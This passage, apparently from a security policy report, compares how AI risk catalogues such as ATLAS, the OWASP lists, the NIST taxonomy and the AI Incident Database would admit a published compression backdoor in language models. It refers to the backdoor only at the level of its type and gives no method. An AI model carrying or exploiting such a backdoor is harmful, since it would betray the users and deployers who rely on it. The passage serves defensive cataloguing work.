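The Incident Database's criteria are almost the opposite of ATLAS's. The database could include an unproven allegation that a backdoored chatbot had hurt someone, but not a backdoor that researchers had shown to work in a laboratory. ATLAS could include the laboratory backdoor, but it has no maturity level for an attack that nobody has shown to work.

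The database's rule keeps out speculation about attacks that may never happen, but it also means people can't learn about a backdoor from the database until someone reports harm or a near miss. For example, a backdoor might qualify as a near miss if a hospital found it in a diagnostic model just before using the model on patients.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents from hazards, which are events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. A backdoored model on a public website might well be a hazard before anyone downloads it, but it is less clear whether one that has never left a laboratory would qualify.

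MITRE's ranking of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses depends even more on existing records. For the 2025 list, MITRE analysed 39,080 CVE records of flaws published in the year to June 2025, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). A flaw needs a CVE record to count, even if it has harmed no one. A backdoored model often fits no CVE record, so this method would probably miss it. MITRE also runs ATLAS, where research can count as evidence, so the difference comes from each list's purpose and not from a general MITRE policy.

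### A compression backdoor under each rule

The table applies each rule to the compression backdoor, which Tian and colleagues published in April 2021. None of the incidents in ATLAS's case studies involves this kind of backdoor. Applying the rules for the web list and the CWE Top 25 is only a thought experiment, because those lists don't cover AI models specifically.

| Reference | Would its rule admit the backdoor? | Level of detail | How soon after April 2021 |
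|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | No, not until real attackers use it | None | No date |
| ATLAS | Yes, on a literal reading of "feasible" | Broad technique for poisoned models | 2 months for the broad technique; no entry of its own after 63 months |
| OWASP LLM list | Yes, with enough votes or as part of another entry | General text on backdoors | 27 months for backdoors in general; not named by the 2025 edition |
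| NIST taxonomy | Yes | Described in the text, without its own code | 47 months at most |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Yes, if the editors agree | At least the general type, a poisoned model from a supplier | At any time, since there are no editions |
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Probably, within a broader entry | General type of attack | By the end of 2023 |
| OWASP web list | Only through the survey, unless testers can find it | One broad category | At the next edition, up to about four years |
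| CWE Top 25 | Only with enough CVE records | Type of software weakness | No date |
| AI Incident Database | No, not until someone alleges harm or near harm | A record of the event | After the first public report |

ATT&CK and the AI Incident Database omit the backdoor solely because of their inclusion rules. Faster editing would not get it listed, because there is no event to record.

The rule explains much less of the delay in ATLAS. NIST clearly accepts laboratory research, yet it still took up to 47 months to include the attack. NIST describes the attack as a recent finding about language models, so its editors may have noticed it only when Egashira and colleagues published their paper in 2024. NIST included it at most 14 months after that paper. Editors seem to need a reason to notice an attack as well as a rule that lets them include it.

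A catalogue's format also affects what it includes. NIST could add the compression backdoor in a few sentences, without deciding whether it needed a new code. MITRE could do the same by adding a sentence and a reference to its Poison AI Model entry, which would take readers almost no extra time.

### Proposals to change the rules

Krishna Sankar's 2024 suggestion of a Top 20 or Top 40 would have given narrow risks more room on OWASP's LLM list. But the longer list would have taken more work to write and update, and been less useful to a developer who needs to know what to fix first.

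The AI Incident Database faced a similar problem. Its definition of an incident required a risk to be realised in an event, but two years after its launch, its review queue had filled with "issues", which were useful reports of possible harm that did not describe an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed indexing issues as well as incidents, following the example of databases in aviation and computer security.

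OWASP could adapt this idea by publishing a watch list of unsuccessful candidates next to its ten entries. In 2024, that list would have included Backdoor Attacks without displacing any of the ten. The editors would have to review it regularly, though, or it would become another list of old proposals.

The AI Exchange plans to map its contents to NIST, ATLAS and the European standards body ETSI, and to fill the gaps, without changing the admission rules. A careful mapping would show that NIST describes compression backdoors and ATLAS has no entry for them. The existing links aren't yet precise enough for this. For data poisoning, which includes backdoors, the Exchange links to NIST's section on targeted poisoning, which covers attacks on a few chosen inputs. NIST describes backdoors in the next section.
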